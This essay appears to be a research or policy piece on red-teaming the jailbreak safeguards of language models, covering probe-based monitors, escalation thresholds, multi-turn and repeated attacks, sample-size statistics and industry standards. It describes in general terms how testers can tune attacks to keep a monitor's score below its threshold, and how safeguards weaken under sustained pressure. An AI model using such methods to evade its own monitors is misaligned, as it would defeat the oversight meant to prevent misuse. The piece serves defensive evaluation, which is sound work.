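Participants in an ordinary bounty programme see only whether the system blocks an answer, so they can't see the probe's score or work on lowering it. Some testers should see the score after every attempt and know the escalation threshold. They succeed if the model gives a useful harmful answer and the score stays below the threshold throughout. The developer can then run the same attack on the complete system to confirm that it gets through.

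The escalation threshold needs this kind of test because developers may have chosen it using old attacks. For their two-stage system without a probe, Cunningham and colleagues set the first stage to flag the vast majority of examples from Anthropic's internal red-teaming data. A threshold chosen this way works well on attacks people have already tried, but it might miss attacks designed to score low.

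Readers can't interpret the result of a campaign without knowing what feedback the testers had. A full programme could use three levels.

| Target | What testers see | What they can find out |
|---|---|---|
| Probe alone | Its score at every token and the escalation threshold | Whether useful harmful answers can stay below the threshold |
| Complete system | The scores of the probe and the external classifier | How the system resists someone with inside information |
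| Complete system | Only what an ordinary user sees | How hard it is for an outsider to find an attack |

A jailbreak that testers find without seeing the probe's scores is more worrying than one they find with them, because any user could in principle repeat it. Developers should also report whether testers learned how the rubric had graded their answers, since someone trying to misuse the model doesn't get that feedback.

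### Testers with different skills

An open bounty programme is a good way to reach skilled jailbreakers, but it may not reach the best of them, such as the outside experts who defeated Anthropic's two-stage system. A developer should therefore also hire experienced attackers, let them use automated tools, and show them which approaches nearly worked for bounty participants.

Red-teaming needs subject experts mainly to judge the answers. Timm and colleagues had five members of FAR.AI's red team label 600 answers from their leaderboard tests. On the 120 answers that two people labelled independently, agreement was high (a Cohen's κ of 0.80, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). But none of the five was a subject expert, and they judged whether an answer was specific and consistent enough for an expert to assess, not whether it was correct. A biologist or security engineer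 could identify the answers that would help someone.

Experts should review the questions too. Timm and colleagues had two experts rate each of 180 technical requests for feasibility and potential harm. The experts agreed less about chemistry and explosives, where many procedures have ordinary industrial or educational uses. Developers should resolve such disagreements before the campaign, because otherwise it will be unclear whether an answer to a disputed question counts as a success.

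Business Standard reports that Anthropic published a paper in November 2026 recommending that subject experts help choose realistic situations and decide what counts as harmful. Anthropic also recommends testing for unnecessary refusals. Experts could do part of this by using the guarded model for their normal work and reporting what it blocks. Without such testing, a probe that blocks most biology requests could appear very robust in the red-teaming campaign.

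### Sample questions, records and long conversations

Cunningham and colleagues found that sample questions with their rubrics made red-teaming more efficient, because participants could see what kind of answer would cause concern. But participants may also learn to satisfy the rubric without getting any real help, as many did in Anthropic's first bounty programme. A developer can reduce this risk by sharing rubrics only for retired questions and having experts read every answer that passes.

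For its later campaigns, Anthropic required participants to document how they developed their attacks. With such records, a developer could tell when several reports came from one idea and count them as one discovery. It could also see which approaches people abandoned and how long they spent on them.

Testers need time and permission to hold long conversations. The probe that Google DeepMind selected missed about a quarter of synthetic multi-turn attacks but very few stored jailbreaks, so testers who use only short prompts could overlook its main weakness. FAR.AI's leaderboard tests do little to fill this gap because each attack was a single message, sometimes with a scripted follow-up that did not depend on the model's answer.

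According to Business Standard, Anthropic's November paper recommends judging the whole conversation and failing the model if it gives an inappropriate answer at any point. Anthropic also suggests having a second AI model play the user, so that each conversation can develop differently. This makes it cheap to test many conversations before people start on the more promising ones.

Persistence matters as well as length. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of tests by an AI safety company, covers safeguards against chemical and biological misuse in 54 models, using both single-turn and multi-turn attacks. In a November 2026 entry, Google's Gemini 4 Neon had a 6.2% chance of giving way to a biological-misuse attack within one attempt. If attempts were independent, 20 of them would succeed at least once with probability

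1 − (1 − 0.062)^20 ≈ 72%

The 72% figure is probably too high because real attempts are not independent. Some requests may resist every attack. Still, iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the tracker found chemical and biological safeguards weakening under sustained pressure. A test that allows only one attempt per question would miss this.

### When to repeat the test

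Developers need to train and test a new probe for each new model. They also need to retest, to a lesser degree, when they change the threshold, the external classifier or the list of what the classifiers should block. The GovAI report also recommends that companies explain how they reassess their safeguards when new findings emerge, which would include a published attack on a similar system.

A full campaign for every change would be impractical. For small changes, a developer could first rerun all the attacks that previously worked. Timm and colleagues recommend turning jailbreaks found in red-teaming into reusable templates for this purpose. Passing shows only that the old attacks no longer work as written. The developer should then ask the red-teamers who found those attacks to try to get them working again, because they know which parts of each attack mattered. If the red-teamers succeed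 quickly, the fix probably blocked only one version of the attack.

### An experiment with and without the probe

To measure how much the probe contributes, a developer would have to red-team the same model with and without it and compare how well similar testers do against each version, because even a good campaign on one system can't show the probe's contribution.

The developer could pair testers who had similar results against an older system, then randomly assign one member of each pair to each version. Both groups would get the same questions, pay, hours and feedback. They wouldn't know which version they were attacking, and they would agree not to share methods until the test ends.

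Testers who remove the probe have to choose what replaces it. They can run the external classifier on every exchange to measure whether the cascade lets through attacks that the classifier would have stopped. This comparison is more useful for finding out how much security is lost by saving compute. Developers who are deciding how to save compute need a different comparison, with a small language model as the first stage, to measure whether a probe does that job better or worse.

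Both versions must also have the same false-positive rate, or one could do better in the comparison by blocking more of everything. The developer should match the versions on harmless questions from the same field as the target questions, because if they are matched only on ordinary chats, one might still flag more harmless scientific requests. The developer should report the rate on ordinary traffic separately.

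The size of the experiment depends heavily on how large an effect it has to detect. Suppose testers find one high-risk vulnerability every 1,736 hours with the probe, as in Anthropic's campaign, and k times as many without it. To collect n discoveries in total, each group needs about

hours per group = 1,736 × n / (1 + k)

The table gives the n that provides roughly an 80% chance of a statistically significant result (two-sided, at the 5% level).

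| Discoveries without the probe, compared with the probe version | Total discoveries needed | Hours per group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 9 | 1,400 |
| 4 times as many | 20 | 6,900 |
| Twice as many | About 70 | 40,500 |

An experiment could therefore detect a tenfold difference if each group spent slightly fewer hours than Anthropic's campaign did. To detect a twofold difference, each group would need about 23 times as many hours as that campaign. These figures assume that discoveries are independent, and each group would need more hours if a few people made most of the discoveries.

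A developer could detect a smaller difference between the groups by measuring an outcome more common than high-risk vulnerabilities. This could be each tester's best result, for example the number of target questions answered in enough detail. About 63 testers per group would give the same 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation between the groups' average results. At 20 hours each, that is 1,260 hours per group. However, a system could prevent more partial successes without stopping more of the attacks that get nearly every question answered.

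Afterwards the developer should run each successful attack on the other version. This takes almost no extra effort and would show, for example, how many attacks worked only because the probe failed to escalate them. It can't replace the random assignment, because the testers adapted each attack to the version they were testing.

### How many hours are enough

Anthropic's campaign gives a starting point for this calculation. If discoveries occur at a constant rate of one per 1,736 hours, the chance of at least one in T hours is

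P(T) = 1 − exp(−T / 1,736)

The last column of the table repeats the calculation for the lowest and highest rates in the exact 95% interval for a single observed event.

| Hours of testing | Chance of at least one discovery | Range from the 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.6% | 0.1% to 27% |
| 500 | 25% | 0.7% to 80% |
| 1,000 | 44% | 1.4% to 96% |
| 10,000 | 99.7% | 14% to nearly 100% |

With one discovery, the true rate could be anywhere from about one per 310 hours to about one per 69,000 hours. The resulting range for 1,000 hours is so wide that the 44% estimate is of little use for planning. It does show why a short campaign proves little, because on the central estimate, 1,000 hours of testing would find nothing 56% of the time even though the system has a weakness that people can find.

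The constant rate is a strong assumption. Testers learn, so they are probably more productive in their tenth hour than in their first, and the rate may fall once they have used up their best ideas. The formula also treats 100 people working for ten hours each as equivalent to ten people working for 100 hours each. The attack on Anthropic's probe system took 30 hours to develop, so a hundred people who each stopped after ten hours might never have found it. Developers should publish the distribution of hours per person as well as the total, and make sure some testers can keep working for weeks.

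The amount of testing needed depends on the claim the developer wants to make. If testers find nothing in T hours, the developer can say with 95% confidence that the rate of discoveries per hour is below about 3/T, because a higher rate would have produced at least one discovery more than 95% of the time. Nobody in Anthropic's campaign found an attack that got answers to all eight questions. By this rule, people with the same skills and access might still find one as often as every 580 hours. To support a claim of less than one discovery per 10,000 hours, testers would have to work for about 30,000 hours without finding anything.

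The developer should set the number of red-teaming hours in advance and complete them even if testers find a successful attack early. Stopping at a convenient moment can make a system look better than it is. Anthropic's public demonstration, for example, would have given too favorable a result if it had ended a few days earlier.

### What existing standards require

Several organisations have published standards or rating systems that bear on jailbreak testing. None of the main ones sets an amount of human testing.

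FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, Version 1.0, is the most concrete standard. Timm and colleagues define it as requiring reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of a listed set of jailbreaks reliably gets practical help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. The list contains the components used in the leaderboard tests, so it leaves out adaptive attacks, which Timm and colleagues say can be particularly effective against the most robust systems. They also say that activation monitors need calibration and validation, but Version 1.0 includes no separate test for them.

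A developer should pass this standard before human red-teaming begins, but GPT-5.6 Sol shows that passing is not enough. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks in its tests of the model, yet AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* describes one that got the model to help with cyberattacks.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. It scores a cyber jailbreak from 0 to 3 on each of capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery (Business Standard, *Explained*), then combines the scores into a rating from low to critical. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, capability gain matters most, because a jailbreak adds little risk if attackers can already get the same help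 elsewhere. The Forum invited comments until 21 December and advised against relying on the draft in the meantime.

Developers can use this framework to decide how urgently to fix a known jailbreak, but not how long to search for one. It also fits poorly with the testing that probes need, in which testers can see the probe's score. That counts as elevated access, and an attack gets a 0 for ease of discovery if finding it requires elevated access. The rating could make the attack look less serious, even though someone without the scores may later find the weakness it reveals.

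Anthropic had proposed a similar scale for cyber jailbreaks in July 2026. Under that proposal, a technique scores 0 for discoverability if finding it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Many attacks from a bounty programme with a non-disclosure agreement would therefore score 0. That makes sense as a measure of immediate danger, but the same attack would get the full discoverability score as soon as somebody published it. Developers should not use either scale to measure a classifier's robustness.

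Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the most capable ones, to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods and to conduct and document adversarial testing. The article does not specify a number of hours or testers, or require people to carry out the attacks. A provider could in principle run adversarial tests on the whole model without anyone trying to defeat its probe.

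Requiring companies to publish the hours of testing, the testers' skills and access, and the number of distinct discoveries would be more useful in these standards than setting a fixed number of hours. Outsiders could then do the calculations above and compare companies. A fixed number would probably do little good, because 1,000 hours by beginners is much weaker evidence than 1,000 hours by experts who can see the scores.

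### Objections to relying on people

Human testing is expensive and slow. At a hypothetical rate of $100 an hour, the 30,000 hours in the earlier example would cost $3 million, and 100 people working 30 hours a week would need ten weeks. The largest AI companies could afford this, but they might not accept the delay for every new model. Most outside testers would have neither the money nor the time. This is a good reason to use people only where cheaper methods have stopped finding weaknesses. Automated tests can first remove the designs that fail against known attacks, and testers who can see the scores should find weaknesses faster than those who can't. Developers can also keep a bounty programme open after deployment, although misusers could already have exploited any weakness found then.

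No amount of human or automated testing can prove that a system has no flaws, and under the 3/T rule, confidence grows slowly even in favourable conditions. But a red-teaming campaign can put an upper bound on how easily people with stated skills and access are likely to find an attack, and it gives the developer specific weaknesses to fix. A company that wants to claim more needs other safeguards that would limit the harm if the classifiers failed.

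The most serious objection to human red-teaming is that AI attackers may already be better at it. Anthropic's results with Anvil, its automated attacker, suggest that the Frontier Model Forum's undated description of red-teaming is out of date. The Forum says that people generally do the work and that automated red-teaming is still under development.

FAR.AI's leaderboard gives some further support to this objection. The human expert did much better than random search, but both were most successful against the same models in the same domains. Across ten combinations of model and domain, their success rates had a rank correlation of 0.93. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert improved attacks on weaknesses that random search had already found. But the rules left the expert little room to discover a new kind of weakness. The expert had to use the same set of components as random search,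 spread the attacks evenly across 23 basic strategies, and write them without adapting to the models' answers.

Cunningham and colleagues argue that human red-teaming must complement synthetic tests because of the risk of overfitting. Anthropic has since published the Anvil results, which weaken the case for having people do most of the searching. The case for having people check what the search finds is stronger. According to Business Standard, Anthropic warned in a November paper that AI judges can overlook harmful information and favour longer answers. An automated attacker that relies on such a judge may spend its time producing long, useless answers and count them as successes.

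For now, it makes sense for skilled people to direct automated attackers and examine the results, as a capable misuser probably would. Developers can learn when to rely less on people by giving people and programs the same access to the same system. If the programs found every distinct weakness that the people found in several such campaigns, including some against new probes, developers would have good reason to leave most of the search to the programs.
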